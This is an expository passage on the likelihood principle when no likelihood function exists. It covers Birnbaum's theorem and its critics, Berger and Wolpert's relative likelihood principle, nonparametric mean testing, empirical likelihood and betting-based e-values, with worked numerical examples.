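On a continuous scale, any exact reading, such as 1.3 cm, usually has probability zero. Statisticians therefore describe readings with a density, which is probability per unit of length. The chance that a reading falls in a narrow interval is roughly the density there times the interval's width. A *null set* is a set of results with probability zero. Changing a density at one point, or on any other set of zero length, does not change any probability.

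Comparing two hypotheses by their densities makes sense only if both densities use the same unit. Densities of normal distributions are measured per unit of length, and for counts of successes each whole number has size one. A rule that assigns sizes to sets of results, as length and counting do, is called a *measure*. A family of distributions is *dominated* if all its members have densities with respect to one measure. This requires that any set of size zero also has probability zero under every member of the family. The space of results must also be divisible into countably many pieces of finite size under that measure.

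The family of all distributions on the number line is not dominated. For each point, it includes a distribution that is certain to produce that point, so a dominating measure would have to give every point a positive size. A measure of the permitted sort can do this for only countably many points, and the line has uncountably many. The counting measure does give every point size one, but a normal distribution has no density with respect to it, because the distribution gives every point probability zero and those zeros cannot add up to one.

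Families like this are common in *nonparametric* statistics, where investigators do not want to assume that measurements follow a normal curve or any other particular shape. Restricting the family to distributions that have ordinary densities restores a likelihood function, but the function has no maximum, because densities with ever taller and narrower spikes at the observed values make the likelihood arbitrarily high.

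Even in an undominated family, any two distributions P and Q have densities with respect to their sum, P + Q, so one can compare them by the ratio of those densities. But each ratio is determined only outside a null set, and with uncountably many pairs, these null sets can together cover every possible result.

### Birnbaum's theorem

Berger and Wolpert wanted a version of the likelihood principle that would hold in such models, and they built it by extending Birnbaum's 1962 derivation. Birnbaum used two premises:

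- **Conditionality.** Suppose a fair coin decides whether a substance goes to a laboratory in New York or one in California, and it goes to California. The evidence is then the same as if nobody had ever considered New York.
- **Sufficiency.** A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the data such that, once one knows the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the unknown parameter. Two results with the same value of a sufficient statistic carry the same evidence.

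In the earlier example, 9 heads and 3 tails came from either planning 12 tosses or tossing until the third tail, with likelihoods in the ratio 220 to 55 for every θ. A mixed experiment could use a separate fair coin to select the plan. A summary of its data could record everything in full, except that these two results would share one label, "9 heads and 3 tails under one plan or the other".

Given that label, the probability that the plan was to make 12 tosses is 220/(220 + 55), or 0.8, whatever θ is. The summary is therefore sufficient, and the two results carry the same evidence within the mixed experiment. By conditionality, each result also carries the same evidence as it would if the investigator had followed its plan without the mixture. So the two original results are equivalent. The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, because θ cancels and the constant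 of proportionality determines the corresponding probability.

Mayo rejects the derivation. In *you should be binge reading the strong likelihood principle* (2018), she says she can show how data may violate the likelihood principle while both premises hold. Her main complaint is that the shared label removes the information about which experiment produced the data, although conditionality requires using it. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) answers that this misunderstands the proof, which never makes the support from a known result depend on an experiment that nobody performed. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, add that Mayo's sufficiency principle differs from the usual one, and that this difference blocks the proof.

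The coin example supports them. A frequentist who reports a significance level of 0.073 for one of the two merged results and 0.033 for the other is treating results with the same sufficient statistic differently. The frequentist thereby rejects Birnbaum's sufficiency premise, which they are entitled to do, but this does not show a gap in the proof.

*What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (Evans, 2013) raises a subtler objection. Suppose an experiment yields two digits. Under hypothesis A, the results 00 and 11 each have probability 0.1, and 01 and 10 each have probability 0.4. Under hypothesis B, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Each digit is 0 half the time under both hypotheses, so either could serve as the coin that chose the laboratory. After the result 00, one may analyse the data as if the first digit had been fixed at 0, or as if the second had. A general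 form of conditionality equates each of these with the original experiment, but it does not directly equate them with each other, since neither comes from the other by fixing a digit.

Evans argues that Birnbaum's theorem needs an unstated assumption that equivalence is transitive. This assumption makes the sufficiency premise unnecessary. Evans regards the theorem as almost vacuous because it depends on a well-known flaw in conditionality.

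Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have checked both Birnbaum's theorem and Evans's results in the proof-checking language Lean, for models with finitely many outcomes and parameter values. A chain of four conditionality steps can join any two results with proportional likelihoods. If each result has definite evidence, and conditionality means that this evidence is equal at each step, then the two results must have equal evidence. The mathematics is therefore no longer in doubt, but people can still dispute whether conditionality should be a claim about equality, and Evans now favours a repaired version that does not lead to the likelihood principle.

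In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger gives a proof that avoids two common responses to Birnbaum's. Gandenberger defends both proofs against the charge of fallacy but urges caution in using them against frequentist methods. That caution seems right, because the proofs show what someone must give up to keep significance levels as measures of evidence, and some people will be willing to give it up.

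### Why continuous data break the simple version

Birnbaum's argument compares the probabilities of particular results. With continuous data, these probabilities are usually all zero, and replacing them with densities leads to an absurdity that D. Basu and V. M. Joshi pointed out.

Suppose a reading is normally distributed around an unknown θ. Readings of 1.3 and 7 should be very different evidence about θ. But we can redefine the density at those two points to equal 1 for every θ, since this doesn't change any probabilities. The two likelihood functions are then identical, so the readings would be equivalent under the likelihood principle. We can do the same for any other pair, so all readings would be equally informative.

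The sufficiency premise has the same defect. A summary that equals the reading, except that it replaces 7 with 1.3, is still sufficient because a reading of exactly 7 has probability zero.

In practice people use the smooth version of the density and don't notice that they have a choice. But the choice can cause mistakes. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (2026) changes a normal density at a single point whose position depends on θ. The statistical model stays the same, but a common textbook criterion for finding a minimal sufficient statistic now fails.

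One could avoid the problem by insisting that instruments record only rounded values. *Principles for Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Basu's view that the universe is "in reality only finite and, therefore, discrete", with continuous models as approximations. On that view, every real experiment has a likelihood function. Berger and Wolpert agree that real sample spaces are finite, but think this matters little in practice because statisticians work with continuous models. They therefore restated the principle to cover those models.

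### The relative likelihood principle

Let E₁ and E₂ be two experiments about the same unknown θ, and let P¹ and P² be the probabilities of their results when θ has a given value. Suppose there are a set U₁ of possible results of E₁, a set U₂ of possible results of E₂, and a one-to-one map φ that pairs each result in U₁ with one in U₂. (The map must be measurable in both directions, a technical condition that ordinary maps satisfy.) Suppose also that there is a positive function c on U₁, *which does not depend on θ*, such that for every θ and every measurable set A within U₂

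P²(A) = ∫ [1/c(x)] P¹(dx), taken over the results x that φ pairs with members of A.

The *relative likelihood principle* (RLP) is that, in this case, x from E₁ and φ(x) from E₂ provide the same evidence about θ for every x in U₁, except those in a set that has probability zero under every θ.

Roughly, each result x is c(x) times as probable in E₁ as the corresponding result is in E₂, whatever the value of θ. For the coin, U₁ contains only "9 heads in 12 tosses", U₂ contains only "third tail on the twelfth toss", and c is 220/55, or 4.

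Berger and Wolpert show in their Theorem 2 that the RLP matches the likelihood principle when the possible results are countable. This is because U₁ and U₂ can then contain one result each, as in the coin example. The integral reduces to a single term, and the condition becomes that the two likelihood functions are proportional. The null-set clause excludes only results that are impossible under every θ.

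With continuous data, the same clause removes Basu and Joshi's absurdity. One can still pair a reading of 1.3 with a reading of 7, and the condition holds trivially because both have probability zero for every θ. But this also places the pair among the permitted exceptions, so the RLP does not make the two readings equivalent. The RLP yields a conclusion only when one pairs whole sets of results that have positive probability for some θ.

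By Theorem 3, the RLP follows from conditionality and sufficiency if both premises allow exceptions on null sets. The proof again uses a fair coin to choose between E₁ and E₂, and a summary that gives x and φ(x) the same label. Given the label, the probability that the result came from E₁ is c(x)/(1 + c(x)), which is 4/5 in the coin example, as before. This probability does not depend on θ, so the summary is sufficient and the rest of Birnbaum's argument still applies. The proof never uses a measure that dominates the whole family, so it also covers models with no likelihood function.

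### Two stopping plans and an unknown distribution

Suppose an engineer measures how long batteries last and treats the lifetimes as independent draws from a distribution F about which nothing is known. The lifetimes, in hours, are 3.1, 4.7, 2.2, 6.0 and 11.4.

Under plan A, the engineer had decided to test exactly five batteries. Under plan B, the engineer tested one at a time, intending to stop at the first to last more than 10 hours, or after 20 batteries if none did. Let U be the set of all sequences of five lifetimes in which only the last exceeds 10 hours. Either plan would end the experiment after any of these sequences, so for every F, any set of them has the same probability under both plans. The map φ leaves each sequence unchanged and c is 1, so by the RLP the five lifetimes carry the same evidence about F under both plans.

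The null-set clause creates no exceptions here. Since F is unrestricted, it could put probability 1/5 on each of the five observed lifetimes, so the observed sequence is not in any set that is null under every F.

A stopping plan may also involve chance. If the engineer tossed a fair coin after each battery and stopped at the first head, the probability of continuing four times and then stopping would be 1/32. This is the value of c for every sequence of five, so the evidence is again the same. Berger and Wolpert prove the general result, with c equal to the probability of continuing at each earlier stage and then stopping. They credit John Pratt with noticing in 1965 that the result holds even where no version of the usual likelihood principle applies.

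A frequentist testing the null hypothesis that at least half of all batteries last more than 10 hours would get a different significance level under each plan. Under plan A, it is the probability that at most one of five batteries lasts that long when the true share is one half, which is 6/32, or 0.19. Under plan B, it is the probability that none of the first four does, which is 1/16, or 0.06. The conflict over stopping therefore does not depend on having a likelihood function.

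Berger and Wolpert derive a similar result about measuring instruments, which they illustrate with a story of Pratt's. A statistician analyses 25 readings, all between 72 and 99, from an instrument that cannot read above 100. The experimenter would have switched to another instrument for anything higher. The statistician then learns that the other instrument was broken and says the analysis must change, because readings above 100 would have been recorded as 100. Under the RLP, the evidence is the same whether or not the other instrument worked, because no reading was above 100.

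These conclusions hold only if the decision to stop depends on nothing but the recorded data and chance unrelated to θ. In another of Berger and Wolpert's examples, a success rate is either 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive about once a second in the first case and once an hour in the second, and the experiment ends with the first observation to arrive after a minute. It matters whether 60 observations took one minute or two and a half days, so the arrival times should be counted as part of the data.

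The argument also requires the two plans to be about the same unknown. David Lane made this point in a discussion printed with the monograph. If θ is the whole distribution of the experiment's results, then two experiments with different stopping plans never share a θ, and the principle loses its interesting consequences. If θ is just a label, even unrelated experiments can share it, so three successes and one failure would be the same evidence about the chance of success in any two sequences of trials. *Strong Likelihood Principle* repeats the first half of Lane's objection, comparing the principle to a law that treats 50 Canadian dollars as equal to 50 US dollars because the numbers are equal.

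Berger and Wolpert reply that θ is usually whatever governs a single observation, not features of the experiment such as when it stops. The battery example fits this description well, because F describes how long batteries last, and the batteries would have lasted just as long under the other plan. The reply is weaker for models whose parameters have no meaning outside one experiment. Lane thought this was typical in regression and time series analysis.

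### Equivalence without a direction

The engineer now knows that plans A and B give the same evidence, but not which hypotheses it supports. Like the ordinary likelihood principle, the RLP only determines when two results are equivalent. It does not determine whether five lifetimes, of which only one exceeds 10 hours, favour the hypothesis that most batteries fail within 10 hours.

The ordinary principle identifies the likelihood function as the thing to report. Berger and Wolpert concede that the RLP offers no comparable summary of the data, so it solves only part of the problem of missing likelihood functions. It does not help with composite hypotheses, since "most batteries fail within 10 hours" covers infinitely many distributions and the RLP provides no way to combine or compare them.

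The law of likelihood gives strange results in an unrestricted family, although a likelihoodist might hope to use it in place of the missing likelihood function because it needs only two distributions at a time. The distribution that puts probability 1/5 on each observed lifetime gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/3,125, while every continuous distribution gives it zero, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. If the true distribution is continuous, every sample will favour some false distribution over it by an infinite likelihood ratio, much as any card drawn from an ordinary deck favours some trick deck over the ordinary one.

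### A reading that is right half the time

Berger and Wolpert give a simpler example with one unknown number, θ, between 0 and 1. With probability 1/2, the observation X equals θ. Otherwise X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of θ.

This family is not dominated, because each θ gives positive probability to its own point. Any two values of θ can still be compared. Suppose X is 0.3. This reading has probability 1/2 if θ is 0.3, but probability zero if θ is 0.7, since a random number hits 0.3 exactly with probability zero. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0.3 is therefore infinite against 0.7, and against every other value. The other values all tie, because under each of them the reading must be the random number, which has the same distribution whatever θ is.

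Infinite support against every rival doesn't prove that θ is 0.3, because the reading is wrong half the time. If every θ was equally probable beforehand, correct readings and random ones are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a reading of 0.3 doesn't indicate which kind it is. The probability that θ is 0.3 is therefore 1/2.

Rounding shows how both figures can be right. Suppose there are only 100 possible values, and the random numbers come from the same 100. The probability of a reading is then 0.505 if it is the true value and 0.005 if any other value is true, so the likelihood ratio is 101. With equal prior probabilities, the odds that the reading is correct rise from 1:99 to 101:99, a probability of 0.505. As the number of possible values grows, the likelihood ratio grows without limit, but the prior odds shrink to match, so the probability approaches 1/2. Royall's distinction between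 evidence and belief therefore covers this example, since the reading is very strong evidence for a value that was very improbable beforehand.

Royall's bound on misleading evidence also holds for any rival chosen beforehand. With 100 values, a particular false value is favoured over the true one only if the reading lands on it, which has probability 0.005. But there are 99 false values, and the probability that one of them is favoured over the true value by a factor of 101 is 0.495.

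The infinite ratio does not reflect how reliable the reading is. Suppose a worse instrument gives the true θ only 1% of the time and a random number otherwise. On the continuous scale, a reading of 0.3 still favours 0.3 infinitely over every rival, and the rivals still tie, so every pairwise comparison is the same as for the better instrument. But with the same uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ is 0.3 is 1% instead of 50%.

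The RLP, as stated above, even makes the two readings equivalent. Let U₁ and U₂ each contain only the reading 0.3. If θ is 0.3, this reading is 50 times as probable with the better instrument as with the worse one. For every other θ, both probabilities are zero, so the first is 50 times the second for every θ. The null-set clause does not exclude this case, because the reading has positive probability if θ is 0.3. The same argument applies to every other reading, so a Bayesian with a uniform prior must violate the principle.

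This seems to be a fault of the idealised model. With 100 possible values, the likelihood ratio is 101 for the better instrument and only about 2 for the worse one. With a million values, the ratios are about a million and 10,000. The likelihood functions are not proportional with any finite number of values, so the likelihood principle does not make the two readings equivalent. They become equivalent only in the limit, where both ratios are infinite. Basu's remark about a discrete universe therefore has more practical use than Berger and Wolpert allowed. When a model without a likelihood function gives a puzzling answer, it is worth checking whether rounding the data removes the puzzle.

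### Birnbaum's counterexample of 1969

By the end of the 1960s Birnbaum had turned against the likelihood principle, and part of the reason was an example much like this one. (Berger and Wolpert attribute the change to the principle's conflict with the demand that a method's stated reliability should hold up over repeated use.)

In the example, someone measures an unknown whole number μ once with an instrument of unknown precision σ. If σ = 0, the reading x equals μ. If σ = 100, the reading can be up to 99 above or below μ, with probabilities that fall steadily from 1% at μ. Whatever the reading, the hypothesis "μ = x and σ = 0" gives it probability 1, and every hypothesis with σ = 100 gives it a probability of at most 1%. So the data seem to favour a perfect instrument over an imprecise one by a factor of at least 100, even when the instrument is imprecise. Birnbaum concluded that the likelihood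 principle would be certain to mislead here.

Lew has two replies. The first is that the question is about σ, so the analysis should remove μ as a nuisance parameter. Lew does this by using only the number of distinct values among the readings. A single reading always yields one distinct value, so the likelihood ratio for σ is 1 and the data are neutral. Averaging over μ with equal weights gives the same answer. This agrees with common sense, since nobody can judge an instrument's precision from a single reading of an unknown quantity.

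Lew's other reply is that the model has two unknowns but only one observation, and that a second reading solves the problem. If the readings differ, σ cannot be 0. If they agree, the best-fitting hypothesis with σ at 0 has a likelihood at least 10,000 times that of any hypothesis with σ at 100. Lew puts the probability of such agreement from an imprecise instrument below 1 in 10,000, but it is about 1 in 150, the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible errors. The likelihood ratio based on the number of distinct values is therefore about 150. Misleading agreement is still rare, so Lew's conclusion holds, but the difference between 150 and 10,000 shows how much maximising over μ exaggerates the evidence.

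The reply about nuisance parameters is better. Having more unknowns than observations cannot be the whole explanation, because the reading that is right half the time has one unknown and one observation, yet it also produces a hypothesis that beats all its rivals whether or not that hypothesis is true.

Birnbaum's own account of likelihood contains a third reply. As Lew reports, Birnbaum wrote that it provides no concept of "evidence supporting a set of parameter points". But "σ is 0" is a set of parameter points, one for each possible μ. The law of likelihood favours only the single point "μ is x and σ is 0" over each imprecise alternative. Extending that support to "σ is 0" requires the generalised law of likelihood, which gives a set the support of its best-supported member. Zhang would therefore have to accept a ratio of 100 in favour of a perfect instrument after any reading, while Royall,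 on his strict view, would not. The example is a strong objection to the generalised law but a much weaker one to the likelihood principle, which does not rank hypotheses.

### Whether "the evidence" exists

Lucien Le Cam, another discussant of Berger and Wolpert's monograph, doubted that an experiment and its result determine something called the evidence, as all these theorems assume. He compared this assumption to the well-known false proof that 1 equals −1, which wrongly treats the square root as an ordinary function.

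Le Cam also recalled a conference where somebody asked how to report the evidence from a trial of a kidney stone drug. George Barnard answered, "report the likelihood function". Le Cam would also have wanted to know the patients' ages and health, who made the drug, how it was supposed to work, and whether the randomisation had left the groups unbalanced. Evidence, in the ordinary sense of the word, includes the reasoning behind the choice of model, which does not appear in the model itself.

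Berger and Wolpert replied that "the evidence" in their theorems can be any report, and that statisticians have to make some report. A standard method that violates the likelihood principle also violates conditionality or sufficiency. This reply defends the theorems well, since they need only a rule for going from results to reports. It does not show that there is one correct report, and Evans's objection about chains of equivalence arises at the same point.

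Le Cam also asked whether *approximately* equal likelihood functions mean approximately equal evidence. For example, a large sample from a distribution with very heavy tails usually has nearly the same likelihood function as a single normal observation. Berger and Wolpert would use the normal approximation if the exact calculation was too hard, and had seen no sign that approximations cause more trouble for their approach than for any other. They are probably right about models with a likelihood function. But in undominated models an approximation can change which results count as the same evidence, as with the two unreliable instruments, which differ on every finite scale but become equivalent on the continuous one.

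In a later reply to Le Cam, Berger and Wolpert distinguished a constructive and a destructive side of the likelihood principle. The constructive side is that the likelihood function summarises what one needs from the experiment, and the destructive side is that measures of evidence which conflict with the principle are suspect. They thought Le Cam's doubts might threaten the constructive side but not the destructive one. When there is no likelihood function, only the destructive side remains. The engineer has a reason to distrust the significance levels of 0.19 and 0.06, but no measure of evidence to replace them.

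## Measuring evidence without a likelihood function

The engineer with the five batteries can measure the evidence about what share of batteries last more than 10 hours by recording only whether each one did. Each record is then like a coin toss. With one of the five batteries lasting that long, the likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p)⁴ under either stopping plan, where p is the share, and the evidence favours a share of 20% over 50% by a factor of 2.6. This does not work for the *mean* lifetime, which depends on how long each battery lasts, not just on whether it passes 10 hours.

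"There is no likelihood" can mean three things. A simulator may define a likelihood that is too complicated to calculate. A hypothesis may fix only one feature of a distribution, such as its mean. Or a hypothesis may not assign the data any probability, as with "some theory nobody has thought of is true".

### Likelihoods that nobody can calculate

Suppose an epidemiologist writes a program that simulates an outbreak person by person. Each infection rate gives the daily case numbers a definite probability, but calculating it would mean adding up the probabilities of every chain of infections that could have produced those numbers. A fixed rate is still a simple hypothesis. The law of likelihood, the GLR and the Bayes factor therefore all apply, and the only difficulty is approximating the likelihoods.

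When the data are simple, one can estimate a likelihood ratio by simulating and counting matches. For 9 heads in 12 tosses, one could simulate 10,000 sets of tosses for each coin. About 2,580 sets would match if the chance of heads was 0.75 and about 540 if it was 0.5, which gives the correct ratio of 4.8. But hardly any simulated outbreak will match a real one day by day, so *approximate Bayesian computation* accepts approximate matches. One repeatedly draws a rate from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the rate if a few summaries of the output, such as the total number of cases, are close to the real ones. The kept rates approximate the posterior distribution.

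The summaries can discard evidence. Suppose two daily counts add up to 4, and the rival models are the Poisson and the geometric, two standard distributions for counts. Under either model, the total contains all the information in the data about the average count. But given a total of 4, counts of 2 then 2 have probability 3/8 under the Poisson and 1/5 under the geometric, while counts of 0 then 4 have probabilities 1/16 and 1/5. Keeping only the total therefore discards a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of the Poisson in the first case and 3.2 in favour of the geometric in the second. Christian Robert and colleagues warned in 2011 that Bayes factors from this method can be wrong for this reason, however many simulations one runs.

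Another approach, which needs no prior, is to train a classifier on equal numbers of data sets simulated under hypotheses A and B. If the classifier is well calibrated and gives the real data an 80% chance of having come from A, the likelihood ratio of A to B is about 4.

### The mean of an unknown distribution

"The mean is zero" is a vaguer hypothesis than "the success rate is above 0.2" because it allows distributions of every shape. In *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956), R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that this vagueness can make testing impossible. As a consequence for one-sided tests, Zhu and Duchi (2026) state in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that if every distribution with a finite mean is allowed, a test of size 5% has power of at most 5% against every alternative, so it does no better than rejecting at random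 5% of the time.

*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) gives a short proof that starts with any distribution with a mean of 1 and replaces it with a mixture. The mixture yields a reading from the original distribution 9,999 times in 10,000, and otherwise yields −9,999, so its mean is zero. But 99% of samples of 100 readings from the mixture do not contain the extreme value, and these have the same distribution as samples from the original. A test that rejects the mixture at most 5% of the time can therefore reject the original at most 5.05% of the time. Making the extreme value rarer and more distant lowers this limit towards 5%. By the same argument, no e-value for "the mean is at most zero" can have an expected value above 1 under any alternative.

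The usual t-test's true error rate can be far above the stated one, and only for this reason does the test appear to escape this result. Suppose a reading is 0.001 with probability 0.999 and −0.999 with probability 0.001. The mean is zero, but in about 90% of samples of 100 every reading is 0.001, and the test rejects the true hypothesis that the mean is zero.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution must have infinite expected length. According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), Bahadur and Savage's result is a special case of a theorem that Charles Kraft published in 1955. Roughly, testing fails when distributions in the null, or mixtures of them, give every event almost the same probability as the alternative does.

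Likelihoodists do not care about size and power, but their own methods also fail here. The law of likelihood does not apply, because "the mean is 0" and "the mean is 1" are both composite. The GLR is always 1, because moving a tiny probability in the best-fitting distribution to a distant value can produce any mean while hardly affecting the fit. A Bayes factor exists given a prior over distributions, but it can depend heavily on how probable the prior makes rare extreme values, and a sample that contains none provides little evidence about their probability.

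Some restriction on the distribution is therefore necessary. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) makes an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tails, and mentions known bounds as another solution. The engineer has a lower bound, because a battery cannot last less than zero hours. With this bound, the engineer can get evidence against "the mean is at most 3 hours", but not against "the mean is at least 100 hours". If one battery in a million lasted 100 million hours, such batteries alone would add 100 hours to the mean, and the engineer would almost certainly never see one.

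### Theories nobody has thought of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for likelihoodists a hypothesis has a well-defined likelihood only if it entails the data or exact probabilities for them. The hypothesis that some theory not yet thought of is true entails neither. Philosophers call it a *catch-all* because it covers every theory except those already under discussion.

Sober would compare a theory only with definite rivals, as in the eclipse example. Some hypotheses that are not negations also lack a definite likelihood. Sober argues that "an intelligent designer made the eye" does not assign a probability to the eye's features until someone adds assumptions about what the designer wanted and could do, and that those assumptions need independent support.

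The philosopher Branden Fitelson argued in 2007 that the law of likelihood can mislead because it ignores catch-alls. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and it is a spade. A spade was certain if the card is the ace of spades and had probability one half if the card is black, so the law favours the ace by a factor of 2. Yet the spade *proves* that the card is black, while leaving twelve other possibilities besides the ace. The law ignores the probability of a spade under each hypothesis's negation, which is 12/51 if the card is not the ace of spades and zero if it is not black. Fitelson discusses a weaker law, which favours one hypothesis over another only if the data are also no more probable under its negation than under the other's, and which therefore does not favour the ace.

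A likelihoodist can reply that the law should apply only to incompatible hypotheses, as it does in Hawthorne's version. This excludes the example, whose hypotheses are compatible because the ace of spades is black. But the restriction does not help a scientist who wants to know whether the data support a theory, rather than whether they support it more than a rival. The deck also supplied probabilities for the negations of the hypotheses, whereas the negation of a scientific theory includes unknown theories, for which no scientist has such probabilities.

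A Bayesian can at least set limits on the Bayes factor for a theory against its negation. Suppose the theory gives the data a probability of 0.5. If it is false, there is a 90% chance that one of its known rivals is true, and these give the data a probability of 0.02 on average. Unknown theories have the remaining 10%, and might give the data any probability from 0 to 1. The Bayes factor is then between 4.2 and 28. If the unknown theories have a 50% chance instead of 10%, it is between 0.98 and 50, so the data may not favour the theory.

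The GLR is useless for comparing a theory with the catch-all. One can always invent an alternative theory under which the data were certain, so the GLR never favours the theory under test.

### Winners and reweighted data

Statisticians have proposed several substitutes for the likelihood function when a hypothesis fixes only a feature of the distribution. In 1956, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz extended maximum likelihood to families of distributions that lack densities with respect to a common measure. They compared distributions two at a time, using densities with respect to the sum of the two. A distribution is the maximum likelihood estimate if no other distribution has a higher density at the observed data when the two are compared. When every distribution is allowed, the estimate is the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of n observations a probability of 1/n.

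This definition is useful for estimation. For example, the Kaplan–Meier curve, which doctors use to show what share of patients survive for a given length of time, is a maximum in this sense. But the definition does not measure the strength of the evidence, because the ratio of the maximum to every continuous distribution is infinite, as with the battery lifetimes.

Art Owen's *empirical likelihood*, from 1988, gives a usable curve by considering only distributions on the observed values. For each possible mean, one chooses the weights with the largest product that make the weighted average of the observations equal that mean. For example, five readings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 have an average of 0.78, with equal weights of 0.2. For a mean of 0.7, the best weights are 0.49 on the lowest reading and only 0.09 on each reading of 0.9. The product of the equal weights is 3.1 times as large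 as the product of these weights, so the data favour a mean of 0.78 over 0.7 by a factor of 3.1.

Zhang, who proposed the generalised law of likelihood, recommended in another 2009 paper that likelihoodists read such ratios as evidence. Zhang conceded that an empirical likelihood is not a true probability density, but argued that in large samples it behaves enough like an ordinary likelihood. It is safer than a parametric likelihood if the parametric model is wrong, but generally uses the data less efficiently if the model is correct. Zhang's large-sample argument relies on behaviour over repeated samples, as Royall's defence of the profile likelihood did. It is also weak for five readings. If they are all at least 0.6, no reweighting can give an average of 0.5, so the ratio against a mean of 0.5 is infinite.

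The ratio is infinite because the calculation excludes unobserved values. If the distribution may put probability anywhere between 0 and 1, the best-fitting distribution with a mean of 0.5 puts about 34% on zero, and the ratio falls to 8.7. If there were no lower bound, the ratio would fall to 1, as Bahadur and Savage's argument implies.

### Distance from the truth

The ecologist and statistician Subhash Lele proposed *evidence functions* in 2004 to compare how close two models are to the process that produced the data. Dennis and colleagues measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the process has density g and a model has density f, this is the average of log(g/f) over data from the process. Subtracting one model's divergence from the other's cancels the unknown g and leaves the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' densities. The observed log-likelihood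 ratio, divided by the number of observations, estimates this average. One can therefore read a likelihood ratio as an estimate of which model is closer to the truth, even if both are false.

This version still needs densities, but *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence* (2021) notes that other measures of divergence could also work, with a suitable penalty for fitted parameters. Suppose one hypothesis is that all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally probable, and the other is that only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 can occur, each with equal probability. The five readings above favour the second by an infinite factor, even if they are multiples of 0.1 only because somebody rounded them. One could instead measure the largest gap between each hypothesis's cumulative probabilities and those of the data. This gap is 0.6 for the first hypothesis and 0.5 for the second,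 so neither fits well and the difference between them is small.

The result then depends on the choice of divergence, and Royall's scale does not apply to a difference of 0.1 between two gaps. *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence* resamples the data many times and recalculates the evidence each time to judge how secure a difference is. This is sensible, but a pure likelihoodist would object to using a sampling distribution. Lele proved that, under regularity conditions, the log-likelihood ratio is the evidence function whose probability of giving strong evidence approaches 1 fastest, which is a reason to prefer it when it exists.

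### A bet against a mean

E-values need no densities. Suppose the null hypothesis is that readings between 0 and 1 have a mean of at most 0.5. Someone starts with £1 and bets against the null. Each reading x multiplies their money by 1 + (x − 0.5), so a reading of 0.9 turns £1 into £1.40 and a reading of 0.3 turns it into 80p. After 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 they have

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.1 = £3.36.

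If the null is true, the expected value of each factor is 0.5 plus the mean, which is at most 1. The factors are independent, so the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, which is also at most 1. No factor can be negative, since the lowest possible reading gives 0.5. The result of 3.36 is therefore an e-value. The proof uses only the distribution's mean, so it covers continuous distributions, distributions on a few points and mixtures of the two, which have no common density.

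The readings need not be independent, as long as each has a mean of at most 0.5 given the earlier ones. The probability that the bettor's money *ever* reaches £k is then at most 1/k, so Royall's bound holds under any stopping plan.

The bettor can also choose how much to risk. The general factor is 1 + λ(x − 0.5), where λ may be anything from 0 to 2.

| λ | Factor for a reading of 0.9 | Money after the five readings | Money if a sixth reading is 0 |
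|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8.71 | 0 |

The same data thus give different e-values, much as different priors give different Bayes factors. One can split the stake evenly over all values of λ, which yields 3.86. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) instead adjusts λ before each reading, using the earlier ones. This often makes more money, but the result depends on the order of the readings, as the split likelihood ratio does. With a fixed λ or a fixed spread of λs, neither the order nor the stopping plan affects the e-value, so it is consistent with the RLP.

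They also bet against every possible mean at once. With λ fixed at 1, the five readings give 7.0 against the hypothesis that the mean is at most 0.3, and 9.7 against the hypothesis that it is at most 0.2. A reader can use a plot of these figures rather like a likelihood curve.

The engineer can also bet against the null hypothesis that the mean lifetime is at most 3 hours. Each lifetime x multiplies half the money by x/3 and leaves the other half unchanged. The five lifetimes give an e-value of 4.1 under both stopping plans. This is only modest evidence about the mean, but measuring it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

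Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025) justified using bets of this form in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*. They proved that, for a single reading x, every e-value for this null is at most 1 + λ(x − 0.5) for some permitted λ. Two distributions in the null show part of the reason. One always yields 0.4, so an e-value can be at most 1 at a reading of 0.4. The other yields 0.9 with probability 5/9 and otherwise 0, so an e-value can be at most 9/5 at a reading of 0.9.

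### Choosing the bet afterwards

The table's 8.71 is also the ratio that the five readings gave when the best-fitting distribution with a mean of 0.5 was allowed to put probability on zero. The two numbers match because, as *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) explains, the money from the best bet in hindsight always equals this kind of nonparametric likelihood ratio. Here all five readings are above 0.5, so the best bet in hindsight is the boldest one.

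The figure of 8.71 is an e-value for someone who chose λ = 2 beforehand, but a GLR for someone who chose it afterwards. This GLR is not an e-value, but Zhu and Duchi prove that its reciprocal is a valid p-value for non-negative data, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003. If the mean is at most 0.5, the probability of a GLR of k or more is therefore at most 1/k for any fixed number of readings. So the GLR obeys Royall's bound here, even though the null and the alternative both allow infinitely many shapes. This is a better result than one would expect from the examples of the trick deck and the ten means. The bound does not extend to optional stopping, which can still push the GLR past any k, as it did for a normal mean.

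### The numeraire

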